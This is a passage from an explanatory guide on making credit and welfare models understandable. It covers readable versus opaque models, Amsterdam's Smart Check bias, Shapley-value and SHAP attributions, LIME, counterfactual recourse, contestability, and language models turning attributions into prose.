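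Lenders choose a cut-off rather than comparing pairs of applicants, and the value of a better ranking depends on where they put it. As a rough illustration, assume that each model's scores follow bell curves of equal width for defaulters and repayers, and that the lender is willing to turn away 10% of the people who would have repaid. Logistic regression would then catch about 35% of defaulters and the neural network about 45%. With 3,040 defaulters among the 20,000 applicants, the neural network would avoid roughly 310 more bad loans. If each one cost €1,000, it would save about €310,000.

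This is a serious gain, but the lender may not need an opaque model to get it. Alcarva compared logistic regression with boosted trees and a neural network, but not with an EBM. On the credit card data in *TabArena*, the EBM closed about nine tenths of the gap between the linear model and the best one. An EBM might not do as well here, but the lender should test one before giving up on readable models.

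The neural network was more accurate than logistic regression but less fair. Alcarva measured fairness with the disparate-impact ratio, which divides the rate at which a disadvantaged group gets a favourable result by the rate for everyone else. A ratio of 1 means the rates are equal. The ratio was 0.67 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the neural network. One method of correcting the bias raised it to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, still higher than the AUC of plain logistic regression. Logistic regression also disadvantaged the group, even though it was readable and had no access to sensitive characteristics.

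### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam had the same problem with Smart Check, an EBM that selected welfare applications for investigation. The city wanted to investigate fewer people, find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated, and treat groups more equally than its caseworkers did.

The model used 15 facts about an applicant, such as their assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model was trained on 3,400 past investigations. Smart Check flagged any application that scored above 0.56, and staff checked flagged applications before any investigation began.

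The city first tested the model on old applications, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* describes what happened, based on the model and aggregate results that investigative journalists obtained from the city. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people of non-Western nationality almost twice as often as Western ones. The city then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, until the difference between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared.

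Before the pilot, the city claimed in *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process and judged applications better than staff. In the 2023 pilot, the city ran nearly 1,600 live applications through the model, and the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. The city stopped the project that November, after spending an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 on a consultant's review.

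Lighthouse Reports and the city still disagree about how well the model worked. Lighthouse Reports found that investigations increased while the chance of finding a problem barely changed. The city's research site, openresearch.amsterdam, says the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false alarms, and calls the bias analysis inconclusive. Some of the reversal could have been chance because there were so few applications.

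Reading the model could not have shown whether it wrongly flagged one nationality more often, because an EBM's curves show only how the score depends on the inputs, and nationality was not an input. To find out, the city needed to know who had been flagged, what investigators then found and each person's nationality. Similarly, the lender's formula shows that a missed payment adds 10 points, but not whether 10 points is too many for one group of borrowers.

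The curves also could not show whether the past cases were a fair guide. The address curve would rise in the same way whether people with several addresses really made more errors or caseworkers had been too suspicious of them. Investigators had judged more than half of the training cases worth investigating, whereas the old process flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. Lighthouse Reports thinks this made the cut-off too low for real applicants. A higher cut-off would have meant fewer investigations, but the low one does not explain why the bias changed direction.

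Openness did help in other ways. A council of benefit recipients and their representatives objected to the use of age, and the city removed it. Journalists could feed an invented applicant into the model and see the result. But the city could have published an opaque model's list of inputs too, and it found the bias by testing outcomes, which works on any model. Readability also doesn't guarantee that staff will follow good advice, since staff in one retail experiment overruled a readable model.

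### When to accept an opaque model

An organisation should start with readable models when its inputs are facts that staff recognise and the decision matters to the person affected. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends beginning with the simplest models, moving up through additive ones, and measuring the gain at each step. For a lender, that could look like this:

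1. Train several readable models on real repayment records, including an EBM with a few pairwise terms.
2. Train the best available opaque model on the same records, and test all of them on recent loans that none of them has seen.
3. Count the difference in decisions at the intended cut-off, such as extra defaults avoided or good borrowers approved, and put a yearly value on it.
4. Estimate what opacity would cost each year, including producing and checking explanations, handling disputes, and errors that staff would have noticed in a readable rule.

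If the difference in performance between the two models is no larger than the variation between test samples, the lender should choose the readable one. If the opaque model is clearly better, engineers should first look for patterns the readable model misses. A single missing pairwise term, like 10DM in the example, may account for much of the gap.

An opaque model is justified if it still has a clear advantage after that, the advantage outweighs the drawbacks of opacity, and the organisation can test the model's results for each group of people it affects. The AUC gain required varies. A gain of 0.003 might pay for itself at a bank with millions of cards, but would probably be worth nothing to a lender with a thousand loans. For photographs or long documents, the advantage will often be large enough. Even then, a readable model can make the recommendation, using facts that an opaque model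 extracts and a person can check, such as the income stated in a letter.

An organisation buying an opaque model can write into the contract that the supplier must report how accurate the readable alternatives are. Rudin has proposed a law that would require such reports from organisations that introduce opaque models. She has also proposed a stricter law that would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions if a readable model performs equally well.

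## Measuring how much each input contributed to a decision

Feature attribution is the most common way to explain an opaque model's decision based on tabular data. A loan officer who now sees only "32%, decline" would also see how many percentage points high debt, the missed payment and the new job each contributed. The usual way to calculate these contributions is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the gains of a joint effort among its participants.

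### Averaging over every order

Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, explain the Shapley value using the example of a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. The profit an employee adds depends on who is already there. The employee's Shapley value is the average profit they add over every order in which the staff could arrive.

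For a model, the inputs take the place of the employees and the output takes the place of the profit. An input can't simply stay away, though, because the model needs a value for each one. The calculation therefore starts from a reference case and replaces its facts with the applicant's, one at a time. Suppose the reference case is someone without high debt, a missed payment or a new job, whose predicted risk is 5%. There are six orders in which to switch to the facts of the applicant at 32%:

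| Order | High debt (D) adds | Missed payment (M) adds | New job (N) adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, N | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| D, N, M | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| M, D, N | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| M, N, D | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| N, D, M | 5 | 20 | 2 |
| N, M, D | 15 | 10 | 2 |
| Average | 10 | 15 | 2 |

The missed payment gets 15 points, high debt 10 and the new job 2. They add up to 27, which is the applicant's 32 minus the reference case's 5.

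In the lender's formula, high debt alone adds 5 points, a missed payment alone adds 10, and the two together add another 10. That extra 10 goes to whichever of the two comes later in the order. Each comes later in half of the orders, so each gets an average of 5 extra points.

The general formula for the share of input i, when there are n inputs, is

**φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]**

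The sum runs over every group S of the other inputs, and |S| is the number of inputs in the group. v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest have the reference case's values. The second bracket is therefore how much the output changes when input i joins that group. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly that group comes before i. For high debt and the group containing only the missed payment, this fraction is 1/6, because only one of the six orders (M, D, N) has the missed payment alone before high debt.

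The case for this formula rests on four rules of fair division, or axioms. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, give versions of them for models:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the reference case's.
- Symmetry: two inputs get equal shares if the model treats them interchangeably and they have the same values as each other, in the applicant's file and in the reference case.
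- Dummy: an input that the model ignores gets nothing.
- Linearity: if a model is the sum of two smaller models, each input's share is the sum of its shares in the two.

These rules produce the same answer as the table. By linearity, the lender can explain each term of 5 + 5D + 10M + 2N + 10DM separately. By the dummy and efficiency rules, D gets all of the 5D term, M all of 10M, and N all of 2N. D and M have the same role in the last term, so by symmetry each gets half of its 10 points. For a given definition of v(S), the Shapley value is the only division that obeys all four rules.

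The rules are easier to defend for dividing money than for describing a model. Sundararajan and Najmi call attribution "a kind of forced linearization" because it reduces the model to one number per input. The officer who reads 15, 10 and 2 can't tell that high debt counts for three times as much when there is also a missed payment. Splitting the joint 10 points equally is a reasonable convention, but it isn't a fact about the model.

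### The choice of reference case

Suppose the lender compares the same applicant with someone who has also missed a payment but has neither high debt nor a new job. The model gives that person a risk of 15%. The missed payment now gets 0 points, because both people have missed one. High debt gets 15 points and the new job gets 2. The main reason for the refusal is now high debt instead of the missed payment, although the model and the applicant have not changed.

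| Reference case | Its risk | High debt | Missed payment | New job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three facts | 5% | 10 | 15 | 2 |
| Missed payment only | 15% | 15 | 0 | 2 |
| High debt only | 10% | 0 | 20 | 2 |
| Average over all eight combinations | 16% | 6.25 | 8.75 | 1 |

Software usually does something like the last row. It takes a sample of past applicants, called the background data, calculates the shares against each one, and averages the results.

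Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measured how often the main reason changes in this way. They simulated credit records, trained a boosted-tree model on them, and explained 400 refusals in each of five runs. They compared each refused applicant with 50 people who had only just passed, chosen either at random or because the model's trees treated them most like the applicant. The main reason differed between the two comparison groups for 32% of refused applicants. Replacing the trained model with the true formula behind the simulated data changed the main reason for only about 7%.

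In the most pronounced example, the applicant had a seriously overdue account and was using 53% of the available credit. Only about half of the randomly chosen people had ever paid late, and on average they also used 53% of their credit, so the late payment explained the whole gap in scores and credit use explained none. The people more similar to the applicant had all paid late but used only 27% of their credit on average, so credit use became the main reason for the gap when the applicant was compared with them.

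Both answers are correct because they answer different questions. The lender has to decide which question the applicant or the officer is asking. US rules on reason codes, the short standard phrases that tell applicants why a lender refused them, do not settle this because they allow comparisons with either people who barely passed or all applicants. A lender should at least fix the reference before it sees any results. Otherwise, a lender that wanted to avoid discussing an applicant's debt could pick the third row of the table.

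Even the way a database records a fact can affect the result. Chen and colleagues describe a model that uses gender, with a reference case in which every input is zero. Being male contributes nothing to a man's prediction if the data records men as 0, but contributes −10 in an equivalent model if the data records men as 1. Using the average as the reference solves this problem, but creates a reference person who is half male and half female. *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* (2025) reports a related effect, in which sorting ages into bands can change the importance of age in an individual's result. A manager who wants to know whether a supplier's model relies on age should therefore ask how the supplier coded age.

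Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, that all of them rely on assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions along with the result. For a loan officer, one line under the chart might be enough, such as "compared with applicants we approved last year".

### SHAP: estimating the shares

The table of orders needed only eight outputs, but that number doubles with every extra input, and real credit models can have hundreds. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), a family of methods for estimating the shares with far less work. The version that works on any model, Kernel SHAP, does the following:

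1. It picks many groups of inputs at random.
2. For each group, it creates artificial applicants who have the real applicant's values for the inputs in the group and values from the background data for the rest. It runs them through the model and averages the outputs.
3. It fits a linear formula that predicts these averages from which inputs were in the group. Very small and very large groups count most in the fit.

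The coefficients of the formula are the estimated shares. Lundberg and Lee proved that, with the right weights in step 3, these coefficients would equal the Shapley values exactly if the program used every possible group.

With a limited number of groups, the estimate contains some random error. Chen and colleagues tested several estimators on boosted-tree models with 10, 79 and 280 inputs. A version of Kernel SHAP that pairs each random group with its opposite approached the right answer fastest on the two smaller models. On the largest, the best methods devoted more computation to inputs whose effects vary a lot and less to those that barely matter. Researchers are still improving the estimates. *PolySHAP* (2026), for instance, adds combinations of inputs to the formula in step 3.

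*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that running SHAP again with a different background sample can change the explanation for the same person and model. A lender that may have to defend an explanation months later should store the background sample and settings along with the result.

*Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) notes in its overview of earlier work that shares can be calculated exactly for some types of model, mainly those with a structure that an algorithm can exploit. For a linear model, each share is the input's weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. For boosted trees, the linearity rule lets a program called TreeSHAP explain each tree separately and add up the results. This is fast because a single tree uses few inputs for any one prediction. A lender with a boosted-tree model can therefore avoid the random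 error from sampling groups, but still has to choose the background data.

Organisations that need explanations within milliseconds, for example to review card payments, can train a second model to predict each input's share. Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) did this for eight versions of the Shapley value in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*. With an all-zero reference case, the quick estimate and the slow one agreed on the most important input about 90% of the time. In the other 10%, the reviewer would see a different main reason without being told that it differed. The explanations in the study made reviewers more confident but no more accurate.

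### LIME: fitting a simple model nearby

LIME, which is older than SHAP, also fits a linear formula to the model's outputs for artificial applicants. It gives more weight to those who resemble the real applicant, because a complicated model may be roughly linear near one case even if it isn't linear overall. It penalises formulas that use many inputs.

The result depends on the size of that neighbourhood. Suppose LIME explains the 32% risk using only that applicant and the three people who differ in a single fact, and leaves out the penalty. The fitted formula gives high debt 15 points, the missed payment 20 and the new job 2. It matches those four outputs exactly, but predicts a risk of −5% for someone with none of the three facts. If LIME instead counts all eight possible applicants equally, the shares become 10, 15 and 2. These happen to match the Shapley values, but the formula now gives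 the applicant a risk of 29.5% instead of 32%.

Lundberg and Lee showed that Kernel SHAP is a form of LIME with particular weights. Those weights make the shares add up to the model's output, which helps an officer who has to account for the whole 32%. LIME's usual weights are rules of thumb and don't guarantee this. But LIME's narrow version is closer to what an applicant may want to know, because the risk would fall by 20 points without the missed payment. Neither method is a more accurate version of the other, and they often give different results on real models.

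### When inputs are correlated

Both methods use made-up applicants, some of whom could not exist. A credit file might contain a card's limit, the balance owed and the percentage of the limit in use. If the program takes the limit and balance from the applicant and the percentage from someone else, it could create a person who owes £4,000 on a £5,000 limit but uses only 10% of it. The model's training data included no one like this, so its output may be meaningless, but it is still included in the average.

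The program can instead keep the correlation by filling in the missing facts only from people who resemble the applicant in the facts it has already switched. Technical writers call the resulting values conditional or observational Shapley values, and the ones that break the correlation marginal or interventional. The conditional method avoids creating impossible people but can give credit to inputs the model never uses.

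In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with a model that predicted deaths within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist measurement. They left body mass index out of the model, but the conditional method still gave it a share of the credit because it is correlated with the inputs the model used.

The same thing could happen to the lender. Suppose its files also record overdrafts, which the model doesn't use, and that everyone with a missed payment has an overdraft and nobody else does. Compared with the average of all eight combinations, the missed payment received 8.75 points and high debt 6.25. The conditional method would split the missed payment's credit with the overdraft, giving each about 4.2 points and high debt about 6.7. High debt would become the main reason for the refusal because of a column the model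 doesn't use.

Chen and Janizek's team argue that the right method depends on the purpose. They trained a model on loans from LendingClub, an online lender, and ranked each applicant's inputs by both methods. They then set the highest-ranked inputs to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the ranking from the marginal method, which breaks the correlation between inputs. This result was close to guaranteed, because the model was linear and the marginal method ranks inputs by almost exactly the change that the test measured. It still confirms that breaking the correlation is the right choice for finding out what moves this particular model's output.

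The conditional method did better in a simulated search for genes that affect how patients respond to a drug, where the researchers cared about the biology rather than which of several correlated genes the model had happened to pick. The method may also help reveal that a model relies on stand-ins for a sensitive characteristic. But Sundararajan and Najmi warn that it may give a large share to an input the model doesn't use, leading someone checking for fairness to conclude wrongly that the model uses it.

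Conditional values are also harder to calculate, because few past applicants match on many facts at once. If every value in an applicant's file is unique, a program that looks for exact matches finds only the applicant and gives every input the same share. Researchers can look for near matches instead, but then they have to decide how close a match must be.

When explaining a refusal, a lender should normally break the correlation, since the applicant is asking about the model. It can avoid the most unrealistic combinations of facts by switching closely linked facts together, as Sudjianto and Burakov do with limit, balance and percentage used. The drawback is that the officer learns only that "card borrowing" counted against the applicant, not whether the balance was too high or the limit too low.

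### Conclusions that an attribution does not support

An input's share of the output does not predict how the output would change if the input changed, even when the lender has chosen a sensible reference and calculated the shares exactly. Suppose the officer reads that high debt contributed 10 points to an applicant's result of 32%. Clearing the debt would lower the result to 17%, under the 20% limit for approval, because it would remove the 5 points due to debt alone and all 10 points that debt shares with the missed payment. The attribution assigns half of those shared points to the missed payment, so an officer who subtracted only debt's 10-point share would get 22% and wrongly tell the applicant that clearing the debt would not be enough.

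A large share also doesn't show that the input causes default in the real world. Losing a job might lead someone to miss a payment now and to default later. The missed payment would then help predict the default without causing it. If a relative covered that payment, the applicant's score would improve more than their finances would. Sarpong and Commey call confusing attribution with causation a major source of misinterpretation in high-stakes settings.

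An attribution also doesn't justify the use of an input. The new job's 2 points, like the address curve in Amsterdam's model, could reflect a real risk or a flaw in the past records. The shares add up even when the prediction is badly wrong.

### How people misread a credit explanation

In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) studied whether people draw such conclusions anyway. They trained a small neural network on real credit records and presented it as a system that decides on requests for a higher credit limit. It scored each applicant from 0 to 100 based on six facts and refused anyone below 50.

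The researchers first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card but had no training in machine learning. Each saw a SHAP chart for an applicant with a score of 31. All nine could identify the most important facts about the applicant and whether each had raised or lowered the score, which is what the chart shows. Four also used it to work out whether increasing a fact's value would raise the score, and three used it to recommend what the applicant should change. One explained that some facts "contributed negatively, so their values were low and we need to increase them". That doesn't follow, because a value could also lower the score by being too high, such as the share of credit already used.

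Showing people other kinds of explanation next to the SHAP chart did not reliably correct them. They tended to stick with the explanation they found most intuitive and read the others as confirming it.

The researchers then ran an online experiment with 316 participants. About half saw SHAP charts, and the rest saw charts of how an applicant's score would change as one fact varied. Within each half, the researchers randomly assigned people to three groups. The first group got the chart and a short note on what it showed. The second could also question a chatbot, which told them when the chart couldn't answer their question and why. The third used the full Explanation Navigator, a chatbot that did the same and then supplied a different explanation that could answer the question.

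After practising on two applicants, everyone answered ten questions about two new ones, without the chatbot. The chart contained the answer to four of the questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation". These were the results for the SHAP charts:

| Group | Correct when the chart had the answer | Correct when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Chart and note | 67.6% | 28.7% |
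| Chatbot that explained the chart's limits | 79.2% | 49.7% |
| Full Explanation Navigator | 80.4% | 65.7% |

People with only the chart and note recognised fewer than three in ten of the questions that were unanswerable from the chart. With the other type of chart, people recognised only 16.4%, and the Navigator raised that to 60.6%. People who had used a chatbot also did better on the questions that were answerable from the chart, so the improvement was not just a habit of choosing "cannot tell".

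The size of the improvement is less certain than the problem. The chatbot groups spent about six minutes longer on the study, and their instructions told them to look for the chart's limits and suggested questions to ask, some very similar to those in the test. Some of the gain probably came from this coaching, and a good training session might achieve much the same. The participants were also members of the public who took the test straight after practising. Loan officers know more about credit and would use the charts for months, so they could do better or become more careless.

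The groups' ratings of how easy the charts were to understand did not differ significantly, even though their test results did, so asking people whether they understood the charts would not have revealed the problem. Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, found a similar reason to be cautious about ratings in a small study of software that produces SHAP explanations. The ten beginners tended to rate the explanations more highly than the ten machine learning experts, who were more likely to find them incomplete.

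An organisation that shows staff a SHAP chart could test them in the same way, with a few questions they cannot answer from the chart. It should also expect staff to want information that the chart does not show. More than three quarters of the questions that participants typed into the chatbots were about such information. For the SHAP charts, the most common question was what the applicant could do to get a better result.

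## Showing what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation, such as "we would have approved the loan if your debt had been lower", can often tell applicants what they could do to get a better result, which a SHAP chart cannot. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed that organisations give these explanations to anyone who asks, because people can use them without understanding the model. The EU's Court of Justice has since suggested that such explanations could satisfy the GDPR.

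### Searching for the smallest change

To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and changes the applicant's data. The lender in the example refuses anyone above 20%, so its program would solve this problem:

**minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) ≤ 20%, with x′ plausible and possible**

x is the applicant's real data and x′ is the changed version. The model predicts a risk of f(x′) for the changed version, and d(x, x′) measures the size of the change. "Plausible" means x′ resembles the data of real people, which rules out a 25-year-old with twenty years in the same job. "Possible" means this applicant could reach x′, which rules out becoming younger.

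The original version by Wachter and colleagues leaves out the last two conditions and turns the first into a penalty:

**min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)**

y′ is the output the applicant wants. The program solves for x′, then raises λ, which makes it more costly to miss the target, and repeats this until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from several random points can produce different answers. The method suits neural networks, because the program can calculate which small change would move the output most. A boosted-tree model's output moves in jumps, so a lender that uses one needs a method that tries out changes instead.

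For the applicant at 32%, there are only three single changes to try:

| Change | New risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No high debt | 17% | approve |
| No missed payment | 12% | approve |
| No new job | 30% | decline |

The Shapley values attributed 15 points to the missed payment and 10 to high debt. An officer who went by the largest share would talk about the missed payment, which the applicant cannot undo. The applicant can pay off the debt, and that would be enough to change the decision, even though debt has the smaller share.

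The missed payment will eventually stop counting, because the model uses only the past year's data. For someone who missed a payment eleven months ago, waiting a month is probably easier than clearing a debt. The program won't find that option unless engineers specify that a missed payment stops counting after a year.

### Measuring the size of a change

If the program only counts how many facts change, removing the debt and removing the missed payment are equally small changes. When the inputs include amounts, the choice of measure matters more. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would give each student an average prediction. Using ordinary squared distance, the search changed one student's grade average from 2.7 to 8.4, on a scale that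 normally ends at 4. This measure treats a grade point and an exam point as equally large, although grades have a much smaller range.

They got more sensible answers by dividing each change by how much the input normally varies:

**d(x, x′) = Σ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ**

MADₖ (the median absolute deviation) is the typical distance between a person's value for input k and the median value. With this measure, the same student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9. The measure also tends to leave most inputs unchanged, which keeps the explanation short. It doesn't work for most yes/no facts, because the MAD is zero whenever more than half of people share the same value. The lender would have to decide how heavily to count a change in D, M or N.

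People disagree about how hard each input is to change. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people pairs of possible changes for invented loan applicants. One change in each pair was smaller by a standard measure, and the other was smaller once the researchers had weighted each input by their estimate of its difficulty. Participants chose the first about 64% of the time, so the researchers' estimates matched their choices less often than chance would. One participant preferred moving from a private employer to a government one to borrowing less.

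In a follow-up with 41 people, a model with weights and limits specific to each person correctly predicted 84% of their choices. They too were judging invented cases, and none had to raise the money.

Even with an agreed measure, a small change may not be a realistic one. Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues (2026), in *RecourseBench*, compared 27 search methods and found no overall best. These are their averages for three methods on a neural network that predicts default from 20 inputs:

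| Method | Found a change that worked | Inputs changed | Size of change | Distance from real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original 2017 method | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| CFVAE | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 |

CFVAE produces the examples most like real applicants, but a person would have to change about twelve things to match one. CoGS usually requires only one or two changes, but its examples don't resemble anyone in the data very closely. A lender can avoid relying on one measure by showing two or three different options, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, and letting the applicant choose.

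### When one change causes another

A counterfactual describes a situation in which the decision would have been different, but not how to reach it. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026) credits this distinction to earlier work by Karimi and colleagues. The simplest searches for counterfactuals treat each input as if it could change without affecting the others. In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) give the example of advice to increase both salary and savings, which ignores that a higher salary would help the savings grow anyway.

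Side effects can also make advice fail. In the lender's model, an applicant with high debt and a missed payment but no new job has a risk of 30%, and clearing the debt would reduce it to 15%. If the applicant moves to a better-paid job to clear the debt, the new job adds 2 points, bringing the risk to 17%. That is still within this lender's limit, but a lender with a limit of 16% would refuse an applicant who had followed its advice.

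Engineers can prevent this with a causal model, which describes how each input affects the others. Wachter and colleagues left causal models out because accurate ones are hard to build, and because people also use counterfactuals to look for mistakes in their data. A clerk who mistypes an income does not change the applicant's savings, so someone checking for such mistakes can reasonably change one input at a time.

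Applicants also differ in what they can change. Budde and colleagues suggest asking them before the search, for example by having them mark the inputs they cannot change and rank the rest by difficulty. In their experiments, ruling out inputs made the advice substantially less plausible and less likely to work. The applicant at 32% who cannot clear the debt cannot get approval now, because removing the new job lowers the risk only to 30%. The lender can help most by telling the applicant when the missed payment will stop counting.

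### When the lender retrains the model

Clearing a debt may take a year, and the lender may have retrained its model by then. The applicant would be at 17% under the current model, three points below the limit, so a slightly stricter model could refuse the loan again. Ahmed and colleagues tested seven methods designed to give advice that still works after such changes. When they replaced one neural network with another trained on different credit records, the share of advice that still worked ranged from 34% to 100%. The method that scored 100% found no working advice for a neural network trained on the COMPAS reoffending data.

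Advice can also stop working because people follow it. König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, imagine an employer whose model scores programmers higher if they are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. If the employer advises rejected applicants to be more active, some will use tools that post automatically every day. Activity then stops being a sign of skill. After the employer retrains the model, activity no longer raises an applicant's score, and the employer rejects people who followed its advice.

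They also ran a test with college data, in which the easiest thing to change reflected good grades without causing them. After they retrained the model, the acceptance rate for people who had followed ordinary counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80%. They had designed the test to favour such changes, so it shows how badly this advice can fail, but not how often.

König and colleagues recommend advising only changes that improve the applicant's real prospects. For a lender, the search would look for the cheapest action a that satisfies

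**P(applicant repays | x, a) ≥ t**

where t is the chance of repayment the lender wants. Ordinary advice requires only that the model approves. Paying off a debt would probably meet the stricter condition, but moving it to an account that the lender can't see would not. Acceptance rates for people who followed this kind of advice stayed the same in all of the tests, although the researchers also constructed a case where it would fail. The practical difficulty is that the lender has to know what causes default, and its records only show what tends to accompany it.

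The GDPR does not directly address advice about future applications, so the lender has to decide what it owes applicants who follow its advice. Wachter and colleagues suggest keeping the old model for people who received advice based on it, or promising them the result by contract if they make the recommended change in time. The lender could, for example, guarantee the loan if the applicant clears the debt within six months and nothing else in the file gets worse. It would then bear the risk that its new model would reject the application, which gives it a reason to recommend only changes that make repayment more likely. A lender that won't promise anything should at least tell applicants that its advice is based only on the current model.

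### Contesting the decision

Advice on what to change assumes that the refusal was right. Applicants who think it was wrong need grounds to challenge it, and two papers from 2026 differ on how far explanations can provide those grounds.

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that an explanation of a model cannot show that its decision about a particular person was wrong. They trained a decision tree on German credit records and found an applicant whom it refused a loan of 1,344 but would have approved for 1,382. If two such similar requests deserve the same answer, the tree must be wrong about one of them. But the mistake could be approving the larger loan, in which case the refusal was correct. A strange explanation therefore shows only that the model makes an error somewhere near the applicant's case, and most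 models do. (This tree was an easy target. It was right 68% of the time, and approving everyone would have been right about 70% of the time.)

Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, ask only whether a counterfactual gives someone enough reason to demand a review, even if it isn't enough to reverse the decision. By that standard, counterfactuals are most useful against discrimination. Suppose an employer's model rejects a candidate but would have selected her for an interview if she were white. She has grounds for complaint even if the model predicted her performance correctly, because the employer should not have used her race. Freiesleben and colleagues set aside ethical objections like this, so the two papers conflict less than they seem to.

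But a few counterfactuals cannot rule out discrimination. Changing only a candidate's race or only her sex might not reverse a rejection, even if changing both would. The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of characteristics. The test also cannot cover a characteristic that the model doesn't take as an input, such as nationality in Amsterdam's welfare model.

A search that recommends only changes people can make can leave out information they need to challenge a decision. *Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) requires the search to leave fixed demographic traits unchanged, so the search can't show that a different race would have changed the decision. Similarly, if the loan officer mentions only the debt, the applicant won't learn that removing the missed payment would also have changed the decision. If the lender recorded that payment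 by mistake, correcting the file would reduce the risk to 12% without the applicant paying off anything. The lender should therefore mention both the debt, which the applicant can pay down, and the missed payment, which the applicant can check for errors.

Huang and Grote point out that a counterfactual may not mention an incorrect entry in an applicant's file, so it is simpler to show applicants the whole file. Freiesleben and colleagues accept an incorrect entry as grounds for reversal if correcting it would change the decision.

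They also accept relevant information that the model never had. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that flags a vegan as likely to develop chronic fatigue because vegan diets are often low in iron. He learns from the counterfactual that the model would not have flagged him if he ate meat. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron, so the usual pattern doesn't apply to him. He needs medical knowledge to make that argument, and someone with the authority to overrule the model has to listen.

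Freiesleben and colleagues' other ground is that equally good models can disagree. Suppose 30 of 100 such models would approve an applicant, and the lender in effect picked one of the 100 at random. Either the 30 or the 70 are wrong about this person, so the chance that the lender picked a wrong one is at least 30%. No explanation of a single model would reveal this disagreement. The disagreement seems a good reason to review the decision but a weaker one to reverse it, since the 70 may well be right. This ground would not help the applicant at 32%, because the formula, the rule and the scorecard that fit the lender's decisions all refuse the loan.

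An organisation that chooses which counterfactuals to show can leave out the embarrassing ones. Both papers therefore recommend letting people ask the model their own what-if questions, and Huang and Grote would add a case worker to help them decide what to ask. The organisation would have to limit the number of questions, because enough answers could expose other people's data or let someone copy the model.

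## Using language models to explain decisions, and explaining theirs

Software presents attributions and counterfactuals as numbers or charts, which many people misread. A language model can turn them into a paragraph that a loan officer or an applicant finds easier to read. A lender can also have the language model score the application and generate an explanation of its score. This is riskier because the lender can check a rewritten attribution against the original numbers but has no similar reference for checking the language model's explanation of its own score.

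### Turning an attribution into prose

For the applicant at 32%, the process has four steps:

1. The lender's model predicts the risk.
2. A SHAP program calculates each fact's share, using someone with none of the three facts as the reference case.
3. Another program puts the prediction, the shares and the applicant's details into a prompt, with instructions about the reader and the length.
4. The language model writes a paragraph.

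A correct paragraph might read: "The model estimates the risk at 32%, compared with 5% for someone without a missed payment, high debt or a new job. The missed payment adds 15 percentage points, the high debt 10 and the new job 2."

The language model can get the numbers wrong, for example by writing that the missed payment accounts for 15% of the risk when it accounts for 15 of the 27 added points, or 56%. It can also generate an unsupported cause, such as "the missed payment shows that the applicant is struggling with debt", when nothing in the prompt explains why the applicant missed the payment. And it can present a false conclusion as certain, such as that clearing the debt would not be enough for approval.

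The language model also can't correct a bad attribution. If the SHAP program used an unsuitable reference case, the paragraph will read well but describe the wrong comparison.

A simple program can catch many wrong numbers by checking that every number in the paragraph also appears in the prompt. Invented causes are harder to catch, so someone has to compare a sample of the paragraphs with the original shares. A lender that sends thousands of similar explanations could avoid both problems by using a fixed sentence with blanks for the numbers. A language model is more useful when the explanation has to cover dozens of inputs or when an officer has follow-up questions.

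### How people and language models rate the text

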